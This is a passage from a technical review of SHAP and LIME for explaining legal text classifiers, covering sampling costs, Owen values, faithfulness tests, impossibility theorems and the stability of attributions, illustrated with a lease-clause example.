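Calculating exact SHAP values requires the model's score for every combination of words, and each extra word doubles the number of combinations. The 18-token sentence from EU legislation that the DIANNA tutorial explained with LIME has 262,144. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible above 20 features. In *Shapley Values*, Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) compare three forms of the formula (the sum over groups, the average over orders and the regression) and find that the computation grows at the same rate in all of them. For longer texts, the software has to estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

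One way is to sample orders of arrival. A common refinement pairs each sampled order with its reverse. For the lease clause, there are three such pairs:

| Sampled order and its reverse | may | not | sublet |
|---|---|---|---|
| may, not, sublet | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| may, sublet, not | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| not, may, sublet | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Exact value | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Each pair of orders preserves the total of 0.80, but "sublet" gets either nothing or 0.15. Efficiency therefore holds however few orders the software samples, but symmetry can fail because random sampling can give one of two equally important words more credit. Consistency can also fail when comparing two classifiers if the software samples different orders for each. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that a single pair gives the exact answer when no effect depends on more than two words together. The lease classifier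 does not meet this condition because its last rise requires all three words.

KernelSHAP instead samples masked versions, and it faces a stricter limit. Each version gives one equation, and the known total gives one more. Mayer and Wüthrich show that with q features, the regression has a unique solution only if the sampled versions give q − 1 independent equations, so 512 tokens require at least 511 versions. The Strasbourg study by El Kacemi and colleagues used 128 versions per case, which give at most 129 equations, including the one for the total, for 512 unknown values. Infinitely many sets of attributions therefore fit the scores equally well.

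Software can still produce attributions by assuming, for example, that only a few tokens matter or that neighbouring tokens share credit equally. These assumptions can be reasonable. If the classifier depends on a handful of words, 128 queries may be enough to find them. But the Shapley properties do not justify these assumptions, so anyone reporting the attributions should state which one the software made.

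An answer can be inaccurate even when there are enough equations to make it unique. Mayer and Wüthrich show that the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many queries. They also derive a formula for the size of the error. In their test on a four-player game, the formula was already accurate at 256 samples. A legal user could therefore ask for a margin of error on each word's value.

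*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) examines how many samples are enough for the error to follow this regular pattern. For KernelSHAP with n features, the sufficient number grows in proportion to n·log⁴n. For LeverageSHAP, a variant that draws its samples differently, it grows in proportion to n·log²n. Going from 256 to 512 tokens roughly triples the number for KernelSHAP and multiplies it by about 2.5 for LeverageSHAP. Both grow much more slowly than Mardaoui and Garreau's bound for LIME, though the bounds guarantee different things. Neither SHAP formula gives the number of queries for a particular judgment, because both leave out a constant factor.

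### Grouping neighbouring tokens

For text, the SHAP software normally uses its partition explainer, which reduces the number of combinations by arranging the tokens in a tree. The text splits into two groups, and each group splits again until only single tokens remain. The method first divides the total between the two largest groups, treating each as one player, and then divides each group's share between its parts. SHAP's notebook *Permutation explainer* describes the results as Owen values, which come from applying the Shapley value repeatedly to nested groups.

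In the lease clause, suppose that "may" and "not" form one group and "sublet" stands alone. The group adds 0.50 when "sublet" is absent and 0.80 when it is present, so it gets the average, 0.65. "Sublet" adds nothing without the group and 0.30 with it, so it gets 0.15. The 0.65 then splits into 0.225 for "may" and 0.425 for "not". This is the same as averaging only the four orders in which "may" and "not" arrive next to each other. A different tree gives different values:

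| | may | not | sublet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Owen values, "may not" grouped | 0.225 | 0.425 | 0.15 |
| Owen values, "not sublet" grouped | 0.30 | 0.425 | 0.075 |

Efficiency and consistency still hold because each value is an average over complete orders. Symmetry no longer holds for words in different branches. "Sublet" gets twice as much in one tree as in the other, so a user has to know the tree as well as the other parts of the game. Grouping "may not" makes sense to a lawyer, but a tree based on punctuation and word order doesn't take legal meaning into account. If the classifier adds up a contribution from each word, all trees give the ordinary Shapley values.

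With a balanced tree, the number of queries needed for exact Owen values grows with the square of the number of tokens, according to SHAP's documentation. This is much slower growth than doubling with every token, but it still requires too many queries for most long texts, so the explainer usually stops early and leaves some groups unsplit. SHAP's *Partition explainer* notebook argues that this is reasonable for text because it makes sense to give credit to a continuous passage.

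The film-review notebook shows how large these passages can be. In one review, a block of 82 tokens received 1.306 in log-odds, more than any other part of the text, and the software had not tested the block's parts separately. In another, a block of 157 tokens received −0.086. That value may be small because nothing in the block mattered, or because strong effects in both directions cancelled out. Effects could cancel in the same way in a paragraph of a judgment that sets out both sides' arguments. When the software summarises such results by token, it divides a block's value equally among its tokens, so each of the 82 gets about 0.016. A ranking of single words can therefore look much more precise than the calculation behind it.

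### The cost for a long legal document

The table compares three text lengths: the EU sentence, the longest input that standard BERT accepts, and the longest input in LexGLUE's arrangement of 64 paragraphs of 128 tokens each. The third column gives the growth rate for exact Owen values rather than a precise number of queries.

| Tokens | Versions for exact Shapley values | Tokens squared, for exact Owen values | KernelExplainer's default samples |
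|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 262,144 | 324 | 2,084 |
| 512 | about 10^154 | 262,144 | 3,072 |
| 8,192 | about 10^2466 | about 67 million | 18,432 |

By default, KernelExplainer uses 2,048 samples plus twice the number of features, which comes to 3,072 samples for a text with 512 features. Each sample requires one run of the classifier for every background text, so 100 background texts would require 307,200 runs.

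*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) gives lower defaults for text: 500 queries per explanation for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME. SHAP's 500 is less than the number of tokens in a full BERT input, so some tokens must share a value. For an 8,192-token case, the blocks of tokens that share a value would have to average at least 16 tokens. SHAP's lower default means it needs less computation than LIME, but it also makes SHAP's explanations less detailed.

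Rawal and colleagues regard even 500 queries as prohibitive for commercial language models, where each query is a paid request. At 500 queries each, explaining the decisions on all 45,004 documents in a review the size of Cormack and Grossman's would take about 22.5 million requests. A legal team could reasonably explain only the disputed documents or a sample.

The players could also be larger units of text, such as sections or paragraphs. If a judgment has ten sections, masking whole sections leaves only 1,024 combinations, so the software can calculate exact Shapley values without sampling error or a tree. For 64 paragraphs, KernelExplainer would take 2,176 samples by default, many more than the 63 independent equations it needs. The result would support a precise statement about each paragraph's share of the score, though it would not show which word in a paragraph mattered. Chhatwal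 and colleagues preferred passages to single words for document review.

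## Which explanation follows the classifier more faithfully

LIME and SHAP gave the words in the lease clause different scores but ranked them in the same order: "not", "may", "sublet". Most faithfulness tests use only the ranking, so the two methods would get the same result on this clause. In longer texts they often rank words differently, so the tests can compare the two methods.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

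The usual definitions come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English datasets. Let m(x) be the classifier's score for the category it predicted, and r the top-ranked words. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good, because the classifier's score should fall when the important words are removed. Low sufficiency is also good, because those words alone should keep the score up. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a lower number means the words come closer to being sufficient.

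If r is just "not", removing it from the lease clause lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.10, so comprehensiveness is 0.80. Keeping only "not" gives a score of 0.30, so sufficiency is 0.60. If r contains both "may" and "not", comprehensiveness stays at 0.80 and sufficiency improves to 0.30. An explanation that put "sublet" first would do worse on both tests, with a comprehensiveness of 0.30 and a sufficiency of 0.80.

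Because the results depend on how many words r contains, DeYoung and colleagues average over several cut-offs. They remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and calculate

AOPC = [1 / (K + 1)] · Σ [m(x) − m(x without r_k)], for k from 0 to K

where r_k is the set of words removed at cut-off k, K is the number of cut-offs, and k = 0 means removing nothing. AOPC stands for area over the perturbation curve. The curve, also called a deletion curve, plots the score against the number of words removed. If the lease words go one at a time in the order "not", "may", "sublet", the score drops from 0.90 to 0.10 at once and stays there, and the AOPC is 0.60. In the reverse order the score falls gradually through 0.60 and 0.30, and the AOPC is 0.425.

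Some researchers instead report the area under the curve as a deletion score, where lower is better. Over the same steps, this area and the area above the curve add up to the original score, so they contain the same information.

These numbers mean little without a random ranking to compare them with. DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME, but not SHAP, with a random ranking, and LIME did better on both measures in all seven datasets, though its lead varied widely. On sentence pairs averaging 16 tokens, LIME's AOPC for comprehensiveness was 0.437 and the random ranking's was 0.081. On film reviews averaging 774 tokens, the figures were 0.187 and 0.058. On reports of medical trials averaging 4,761 tokens, they were almost the same, at 0.006 and −0.001. The classifier for the trial reports was an older and much less accurate model, so length may not be the whole cause, but the result is still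 discouraging for explaining predictions about long judgments.

The film reviews also show why agreement with people is a poor substitute for these tests. BERT's attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each token, agreed more closely than LIME with the words annotators marked (0.417 against 0.280), but their comprehensiveness was lower than LIME's, at 0.129.

### Unnatural text and the case for retraining

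The main objection to these tests is that they feed the classifier text with words missing, as LIME and SHAP do. A lower score from the classifier may then reflect the damage to the text rather than the importance of the missing words. A test that masks text the way LIME and SHAP do may also favour them over a method that better describes how the classifier behaves on real documents.

Masked text is also easy to recognise, which makes the scores easy to manipulate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates this with an algorithm that detects the test inputs and changes the classifier's output on them. On the medical trial reports, the algorithm raised the comprehensiveness of a random ranking from 0.05 to 0.65, while LIME scored 0.16 without it. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary text did not change. A high score from a vendor's own test is therefore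 weak evidence of faithfulness unless someone else can run the classifier.

One reply is ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. Researchers remove the top-ranked features from the data, train a new model on what is left, and measure how much accuracy it loses. Because the new model has learned from text with gaps, the loss cannot be due to the gaps being unfamiliar. DeYoung and colleagues point out that their AOPC reuses the existing model instead.

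But retraining produces a different model from the one being explained. Suppose a lease classifier relies only on "not", and almost every prohibition in the training data also contains "sublet". If researchers delete "not" everywhere and retrain, the new model can learn to use "sublet" and be just as accurate. "Not" would then appear unimportant under ROAR, although the original classifier used nothing else. The gaps left by deleted words can also reveal the class. If the top-ranked word is usually the fourth in a prohibition and the third in an obligation, the new model can learn to classify clauses by the gap's position.

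Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Comparing LIME, SHAP and a random ranking at five cut-offs, with five training runs each, would mean fine-tuning 75 models and explaining every training document. For the 9,000 Strasbourg training cases, at 128 masked versions and ten background texts per case, SHAP alone would need about 11.5 million runs of the classifier. The result would be an average over the dataset, so a lawyer could not use it to judge whether the explanation of one particular case was faithful.

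### SHAP against LIME on text

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to produce explanations and compared it with eight existing methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP. Their text data were film reviews from IMDb and news articles from AG News. For each dataset, they explained two classifiers, an LSTM (an older design that reads words in sequence) and a Transformer (the design that BERT uses). They ranked every method by its scores on ten faithfulness metrics and averaged its ranks.

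The table also includes occlusion, which removes one token at a time and records the change. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Classifier and data | Deletion score: LIME | KernelSHAP | Occlusion | Average rank of nine: LIME | KernelSHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDb | 0.551 | 0.508 | 0.169 | 7.7 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.638 | 0.655 | 0.210 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
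| LSTM, AG News | 0.284 | 0.496 | 0.122 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| Transformer, AG News | 0.285 | 0.328 | 0.163 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 2.7 |

KernelSHAP has the better average rank in three of the four rows, and LIME has the better deletion score in three of the four. Over all 40 comparisons, KernelSHAP wins 27 and LIME 13. Several of the metrics overlap, so this count is less informative than it looks. For example, region perturbation is the average drop in the score as features are removed. Its sum with the deletion score is therefore roughly the same for both methods, and the same method always does better on both metrics.

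The more serious problem is that Guo and colleagues gave LIME and KernelSHAP only ten masked samples per text. The maximum text length ranged from 128 to 500 tokens, depending on the classifier. LIME's own software and SHAP's KernelExplainer use thousands of samples by default. Ten are far too few to locate the important words in a text of 128 tokens, so these results mostly compare how the software behaves with so few samples.

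Occlusion, which deletes words one at a time, beat both LIME and SHAP on both measures in every row. This may only be because it was allowed more queries, since it runs the classifier once for each token. Still, anyone limited to a few hundred queries should consider occlusion before LIME or SHAP. It does miss a word whose effect another word duplicates.

### Two comparisons on tabular data

Two studies from 2026 compare SHAP and LIME on tables of numbers, where each feature is a column such as household income, with opposite results.

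In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) studied Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that predict about equally well. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best, leaving 16 models for Californian house prices and 27 for wine quality. They then shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount and checked whether the features with the largest attributions also changed the prediction most. They compared the two orders using a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match, and random attributions scored about 0.

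| Tabular dataset | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.711 | 0.626 |
| Wine quality | 0.313 | 0.290 |

LIME scores higher on both datasets, but its lead on wine is small, and the study used only 50 test inputs per dataset. The scores differ much more between datasets than between methods. Spieker and colleagues attribute the low scores on wine to its eleven correlated chemical measurements. Words in a document are also correlated, and there are many more of them.

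The sizes of the attributions were less reliable than their order. Spieker and colleagues checked whether the ratio between the top two attributions roughly matched the ratio between the two features' effects. On house prices, the ratios didn't match in 51% of cases for SHAP and 33% for LIME, and on wine they didn't match in about 70% for both. The lease clause has the same problem. Deleting "not" lowers the score by 0.80 and deleting "may" lowers it by 0.60, so "not" has a third more effect. SHAP's values make "not" look 80% more important, and equal-weight LIME's values make it look almost 90% more important. For between 26% and 33% of the features with attributions near zero, shifting the feature still changed the prediction or the explanation by more than the tolerance.

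SHAP picked out different top features for different models more often than LIME did. The top feature differed between two models in 10% to 12% of SHAP comparisons, but in only 3% of LIME comparisons on house prices and under 1% on wine. Much of this extra variety seems to come from the explanation method rather than from real differences between the models, because in 66% to 76% of the cases where SHAP's top features differed, the models did not differ in sensitivity in the way the explanations implied.

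The other study is Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, which used 253 records on food security in Madagascar. Its figures need careful reading. The researchers replace the top k features with their average values and calculate

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / |f(x)|

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They describe a fidelity near 1 as a sign that removing the features noticeably changed the prediction. The formula gives the opposite result: if removal changes nothing, the fraction is zero and fidelity is 1. A lower number therefore indicates a better explanation.

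Read this way, the study favours SHAP. For all six models, removing SHAP's top three features changed the prediction more than removing LIME's top three. The difference was small for most models, such as a random forest (14.2% against 12.5%), but large for the neural network (16.1% against 1.6%).

The same error affects the overall "Trust Score", which is the average of fidelity and robustness. Robustness is how stable an explanation remains when the input changes slightly. The neural network's Trust Score was 0.812 with LIME and 0.729 with SHAP. Reversing the fidelity term changes these to about 0.43 and 0.47, which puts SHAP ahead. The error does not affect the robustness figures. SHAP was more robust on the two original tree-based models (0.902 against 0.700, and 0.978 against 0.658), while LIME was slightly more robust on the original neural network (0.738 against 0.694).

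The two studies probably reached different results because they used different tests, and each method did better on the test more like its own procedure. Shifting one feature slightly tests the model close to the actual input, where LIME fits its surrogate. Replacing several features with average values compares the input with a typical one, which is close to what SHAP does with its background data.

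### SHAP on Strasbourg cases

El Kacemi and colleagues tested SHAP, but not LIME, on legal text. They fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT on the human rights cases five times with different random seeds. They then calculated KernelSHAP attributions for 200 test cases, using ten background samples and 128 masked versions of each case. To measure sufficiency, they kept the top 1%, 5% or 10% of tokens, replaced the rest with mask tokens, and recorded the absolute change in probability. They averaged this change over the seven articles with enough test cases.

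They repeated the test with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual text. They also repeated it on classifiers trained with an extra penalty, meant to reduce stereotyping. Lower is better throughout:

| Tokens kept | SHAP, ordinary classifier | SHAP, with penalty | Integrated gradients, ordinary classifier | Integrated gradients, with penalty |
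|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1289 | 0.1601 | 0.1284 | 0.1677 |
| 5% | 0.1282 | 0.1697 | 0.1264 | 0.1952 |
| 10% | 0.1277 | 0.1803 | 0.1237 | 0.2572 |

For the ordinary classifier, SHAP's sufficiency improves by only 0.0012 when the share of top-ranked tokens kept rises from 1% to 10%. In a 512-token input, that is an increase from about five tokens to about 51. If SHAP had ranked the tokens well, adding those 46 tokens should have brought the probability noticeably closer to the original.

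The most likely reason is that the classifier gives much the same score to a text that is at least 90% mask tokens, whichever words remain. The 0.13 would then mostly measure the gap between the classifier's usual output and its output on mostly masked text. That gap can be small even if the explanation is useless. Most articles do not apply to most cases, so the classifier may give them a low probability with or without the text.

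El Kacemi and colleagues did not test a random ranking, which would have shown whether the SHAP ranking was better than chance. If five random tokens also scored about 0.13, the SHAP ranking would have added nothing. Integrated gradients scored about the same as SHAP, but this could mean either that both methods found the same important tokens or that the test could not distinguish between rankings. KernelSHAP was also at a disadvantage because 128 masked versions cannot determine separate values for 512 tokens.

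The study mainly tested whether making a classifier fairer also changes its explanations. The penalty pushed apart the model's internal representations of 38 pairs of opposites, such as "honest" and "deceptive" or "capable" and "incapable", but it did not make the predictions fairer. The average gap between groups in how often the classifier predicted an article rose from 0.149 to 0.156 for gender and fell from 0.119 to 0.117 for ethnicity. Both changes were within the normal variation between training runs. Accuracy, measured by macro F1 (which gives every article equal weight), fell from 0.670 to 0.656. Sufficiency got worse in all five runs at every cut-off.

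Pairing the same words at random had much the same effect, raising SHAP's sufficiency at 5% from 0.123 to 0.162, so the stereotype theory behind the pairs did not cause the change. The fairness result is less certain than the sufficiency result, because the researchers identified groups by keywords, and 931 of the 1,000 test cases contained a gender keyword. But they are right that auditors have to measure a classifier's fairness directly, because a change in explanation scores may be unrelated to fairness.

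It is less clear that the explanations became less faithful. With the penalty, keeping more of the top-ranked tokens moved the prediction further from the original, which is odd for any ranking. The penalty may instead have changed how the classifier reacts to mask tokens, as El Kacemi and colleagues acknowledge. Here too, a random ranking would have helped, because if its sufficiency had worsened by the same amount, the cause would be the classifier's response to masked text.

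### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some questions no amount of sampling would make SHAP reliable. Better experiments might still show that either SHAP or LIME is clearly more faithful to the classifier.

"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" considers a user who sees only the attributions and wants to know how the model behaves near the input, for example whether raising a feature would raise the score. The theorem covers methods that, like SHAP, are complete and linear. Completeness, also called efficiency, means that the attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

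There are two assumptions. The baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size do. Under these conditions, any rule for drawing conclusions from the attributions satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the probability of correctly reporting its absence. Each is calculated for the model that gives the lowest value. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

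The proof is easiest to follow with one feature, where completeness fixes the attribution as f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Raising or lowering f far from x, while leaving it unchanged near x, changes that average and can give the attribution any desired value. We therefore can't infer anything certain about the slope near x from the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same construction works with many features.

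The theorem describes the worst case. It does not show that SHAP is usually wrong, and a model trained on real data is not an arbitrary member of its class. The researchers therefore also ran experiments on eight tabular and image datasets, where SHAP came close to random guessing at deciding which way to change a feature and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to it. The theorem does not cover LIME, which is not complete. In the experiments, LIME could beat SHAP on simple tabular data but was no better than guessing on images.

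None of the experiments used text, and the theorem does not apply directly to word masking because it assumes continuous features. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few possible values, but a masked word feature has only two, present or absent.

SHAP and LIME can both give zero weight to a word that affects the classifier's score. A lease classifier might give a clause a prohibition score of 0.40 without "may" or "not", 0.10 with "may" alone, 0.50 with "not" alone and 0.80 with both. These scores are reasonable, because "may" suggests a permission unless "not" follows it. "May" lowers the score by 0.30 when "not" is absent and raises it by 0.30 when "not" is present, so its Shapley value is zero. Equal-weight LIME also gives it zero. Yet deleting "may" from the clause with both words would lower the score from 0.80 to 0.50, so a lawyer would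 be wrong to conclude from the zero that the word made no difference.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question first and then querying the model directly. For example, the simplest way to find out whether the classifier would still have called the clause a prohibition without "may" is to delete the word and run the classifier again.

### Whether SHAP's axioms make it more faithful

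The evidence does not show whether SHAP or LIME follows the classifier more faithfully. Each does better in some comparisons, the only direct comparison on text used ten samples, and the results on tabular data depend on which test is used.

There is also no theoretical reason to expect SHAP to do better than LIME. SHAP's properties govern how to divide a score fairly among words, while high comprehensiveness requires finding the group of words whose removal lowers the score most. The words with the highest Shapley values may not be that group when words duplicate each other, as they often do in legal drafting. Suppose that a classifier adds 0.50 to a clause's score if it contains "null" or "void", with no extra credit for having both, and 0.30 if it contains "without". In a clause with all three words, the Shapley values are 0.25 for "null", 0.25 for "void" and 0.30 for "without". The two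 top-ranked words are therefore "without" and either "null" or "void". Removing them lowers the score by only 0.30, because the other word of the pair is still there. Removing "null" and "void" would lower it by 0.50, so the ranking misses the best two words to remove even though the values satisfy every Shapley property.

Equal-weight LIME would give the same three values and fail in the same way. Choosing the more faithful method therefore requires testing both on the classifier and documents in question, with the same number of queries for each and a random ranking for comparison.

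## How consistent the explanations are

Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires rerunning the classifier many times. Comparing two explanations is easier, and the other side in a legal dispute would notice any disagreement between them. The Shapley consistency property can be proved mathematically, but researchers have to measure the other kinds of consistency, and the results depend heavily on the measure they choose.

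### Measuring how well two explanations agree

Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, used LIME to explain a classifier that suggests a diagnosis from a patient's description of symptoms. In one short text about heartburn, they changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". The six top-ranked words changed as follows:

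| Rank | Original text | Reworded text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | heartburn | heartburn |
| 2 | eat | choking |
| 3 | vomit | puked |
| 4 | choking | eat |
| 5 | feel | like |
| 6 | lot | pain |

The simplest measure is the share of the top words that appear in both lists, which is three out of six, or 0.50. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists, which gives 3/9, or 0.33. Rank agreement counts only words with the same position in both lists. Only "heartburn" qualifies, so the result is 1/6, or 0.17.

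Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list:

RBO = (1 − p) · Σ p^(d−1) · (share of the top d words that both lists contain)

The sum runs over every depth d, and the researcher chooses p, a number between 0 and 1. With p = 0.5, the first word alone carries half the weight, and the two explanations score 0.75. Over the complete lists, the nine measures that Burger and colleagues compared give this pair scores from 0.10 to 0.90. The lowest score comes from a measure they call Kendall's tau, although their formula only counts the positions at which the two lists have different words.

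Burger and colleagues propose giving partial credit for synonyms, so that replacing "vomit" with "puked" counts as a small change. This makes sense for symptoms but is riskier in law, because words that may be listed as synonyms in a thesaurus, such as "terminate" and "rescind", have different meanings in contract law.

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings of the same words. It is 1 if the order is the same, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To measure LIME's consistency on images of documents, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages this correlation over all pairs of R repeated runs:

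consistency = [2 / (R(R − 1))] · Σ ρ(run a, run b), for all a < b

Ten runs give 45 pairs to compare. The same formula works for words, but a judgment contains hundreds of words with attributions near zero, and their order may be mostly noise. This can make the correlation low even if the top five words never change, so it is best to report the overlap of the top words as well.

### Repeated runs and the random seed

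LIME's explanations vary because each run draws its own masked copies of the text. The effect is easiest to see in the lease clause if each run uses only the full sentence and three copies, just enough to determine three coefficients and an intercept. Without the ridge penalty, two such runs could give:

| Words kept in the three copies | may | not | sublet |
|---|---|---|---|
| none / not / may + not | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
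| none / sublet / may + sublet | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Both surrogates explain the same classifier and match all four of their scores exactly, but "not" ranks last in one run and first in the other. With the default 5,000 copies, each masked version of this clause would appear hundreds of times, and the coefficients would hardly change from run to run. But in a judgment with hundreds of distinct words, two runs will share few masked copies.

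Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured how much LIME's explanations vary when the text and the classifier stay the same. They changed the number of altered copies of the text that LIME used, from 1,000 to 7,000, and compared each explanation with the one from 5,000 copies. The average similarity was 82% for tweets, 84% for descriptions of symptoms, and 71.5% for film reviews, the longest texts. Below about 4,000 copies, small changes in the number made a large difference to the explanations of the reviews. The number of copies and the random seed changed together, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the seed.

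Length had a similar effect in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), which applied LIME to logs of business processes. Across datasets, the correlation between average log length and LIME's run-to-run stability was −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for a tree-based model. Because the effect varied by model, long texts are a reason to check LIME's stability on the particular classifier.

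Exact SHAP values involve no random choice, so they do not vary between runs. According to *RelShap* (2026), KernelSHAP evaluates every combination of words if the number of samples allows it and otherwise samples combinations at random. The default number of samples is enough to cover all 2,046 combinations for an 11-word text (excluding the full and empty texts), but not the 4,094 for a 12-word text.

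For longer texts, KernelSHAP first covers the versions that keep or remove a single word, if it has enough samples, then those that keep or remove larger groups. It chooses the rest of its sample at random, which *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) identifies as the likely main source of its instability. In that study, 20 explanations of one record in a table of bean measurements, with 200 samples each, had a Jaccard index of 0.74. A 512-token text has 1,024 versions that keep or remove a single token and more than 261,000 that keep or remove two, so at least two thirds of the default 3,072 samples would be random. SHAP's partition explainer follows a fixed tree, so its results should vary much less.

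The background data can also make explanations vary. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same predictions five times, each with a different random set of 100 background records. In one example, a model predicted with high confidence that a loan applicant was a bad risk. The top three factors in one run were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan, while in another they were savings, the applicant's current account and credit history. They tested only tabular data, but a text classifier that uses word counts and a background of other documents could have the same problem.

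Hwang and colleagues also found that the distance between two sets of attributions can be small even when the top feature changes. This happens easily when two features have nearly equal attribution values, and a reader who sees only a ranked list can't tell that they were nearly tied.

Fixing the random seed makes the software draw the same masked texts every time, so another expert can reproduce the explanation exactly. This helps with record-keeping, but the explanation still depends on a single random draw. A stability test that reuses the seed will give a perfect score however noisy the method is. Someone could also try many seeds and report only the one with the most convenient result. If one seed in ten puts a harmless word at the top of the list, trying 20 seeds gives an 88% chance of finding at least one that does. Anyone relying on a sampled explanation should therefore show the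 results for several seeds, chosen in advance.

### Similar texts

Honegger's master's thesis, *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), was an early attempt to compare the consistency of LIME and SHAP. Honegger proposed three rules: identical inputs must have identical explanations, different inputs must have different explanations, and similar inputs must have similar explanations. The comparison used tables of Seattle house prices and machine failures.

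SHAP satisfied the first rule in every case and LIME in none. Honegger counted LIME as failing because it repeats an explanation only if the user fixes the random seed. For the house prices, he used a version of SHAP designed for tree-based models, which needs no random sampling. For a neural network that predicted machine failures, he used KernelSHAP, which he described as generating all possible combinations. If it did, a perfect score would be expected, but a user who runs KernelSHAP with a smaller sample may not get the same result.

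Honegger tested the third rule on house prices by checking whether the houses most similar to a given house also had the most similar explanations. The average rank correlation was 0.70 for SHAP and 0.49 for LIME. But SHAP is not always more stable than LIME. For a neural network trained on a table of personal data, *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) gave SHAP a robustness score of 13.50 and LIME 17.77. Scores below 50 count as highly unstable. DeepLIFT, which uses the network's internal structure, scored 85.03.

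Honegger's second rule, that different inputs must have different explanations, suits text badly. If two lease clauses differ only in the tenant's name and the classifier ignores names, their explanations should be the same. Honegger recognised this problem and assumed that the model has no more degrees of freedom than its task requires, but a language model with 110 million parameters hardly meets that condition.

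*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Explanation Stability Score for text. The researchers calculate SHAP values for film reviews classified by BERT and two related models, then average the cosine similarity between the values for all pairs of reviews with the same label. A score of 1 means that the values follow the same pattern in every review.

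This measures something different from stability under small changes. A lease classifier might recognise one prohibition by "may not" and another by "is forbidden to", and a faithful method should then explain them differently. Sakib and colleagues also replace words with synonyms, but they calculate a separate average for the reworded reviews instead of comparing each review with its own rewording. The average could therefore stay the same even if every explanation changed. They acknowledge that the score also includes noise from SHAP itself.

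Burger and colleagues (2025) searched for small changes in wording that would leave a text's predicted category the same but reduce the similarity between LIME's explanations of the original and reworded texts to 50% or less. When similarity was measured with their version of Kendall's tau, the search succeeded for every text in both datasets. With rank-biased overlap (p = 0.9), it succeeded for only 7% of the tweets and 8% of the symptom descriptions. These are worst cases, since the search looked for the synonyms that reduced similarity most, but they show that LIME can look either very unstable or fairly stable depending on the measure.

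### Same explanation, same prediction

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define consistency as a relation between explanations and predictions. Take all the texts that receive the same explanation as text x. The consistency at x is the probability that a text drawn at random from this group also receives the same prediction as x:

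m(x) = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x) ]

where f gives the prediction and e the explanation. Averaging m(x) over all texts gives the consistency of the whole system. For example, suppose that an explanation consists only of the top-ranked word, and that this word is "not" for ten clauses, of which the classifier labels eight as prohibitions. The consistency is 0.8 for each of the eight and 0.2 for each of the other two, so the average for the group is 0.68.

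The measure resembles the legal principle of treating like cases alike. If a court gave identical reasons for granting one application and refusing another, a lawyer would conclude that the reasons were incomplete. However, the measure doesn't test whether the reasons are good. A classifier that decided every case by the number of full stops in the text would score perfectly if its explanations showed this.

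Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP has perfect consistency. Its attributions add up to the prediction minus a constant, so two inputs with the same attributions must have the same prediction. LIME has no such guarantee, because its coefficients do not have to add up to the prediction.

The proof requires the baseline to be the same for every input, but with text it may vary, as it did in SHAP's film-review notebook. If two texts had baselines of 0.10 and 0.33 and the attributions added 0.30 to each, their final scores would be 0.40 and 0.63, on opposite sides of a 0.50 threshold. The explanation therefore has to include the baseline. The proof also covers only complete explanations, so it doesn't apply when a lawyer sees just the top ten words.

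Two judgments will almost never have exactly the same full list of attributions. Dasgupta and colleagues show that nobody can check consistency from examples unless many inputs share an explanation. An auditor would therefore have to simplify the explanations first, for instance to the three top-ranked words, and then measure how often judgments with the same simplified explanation get the same prediction.

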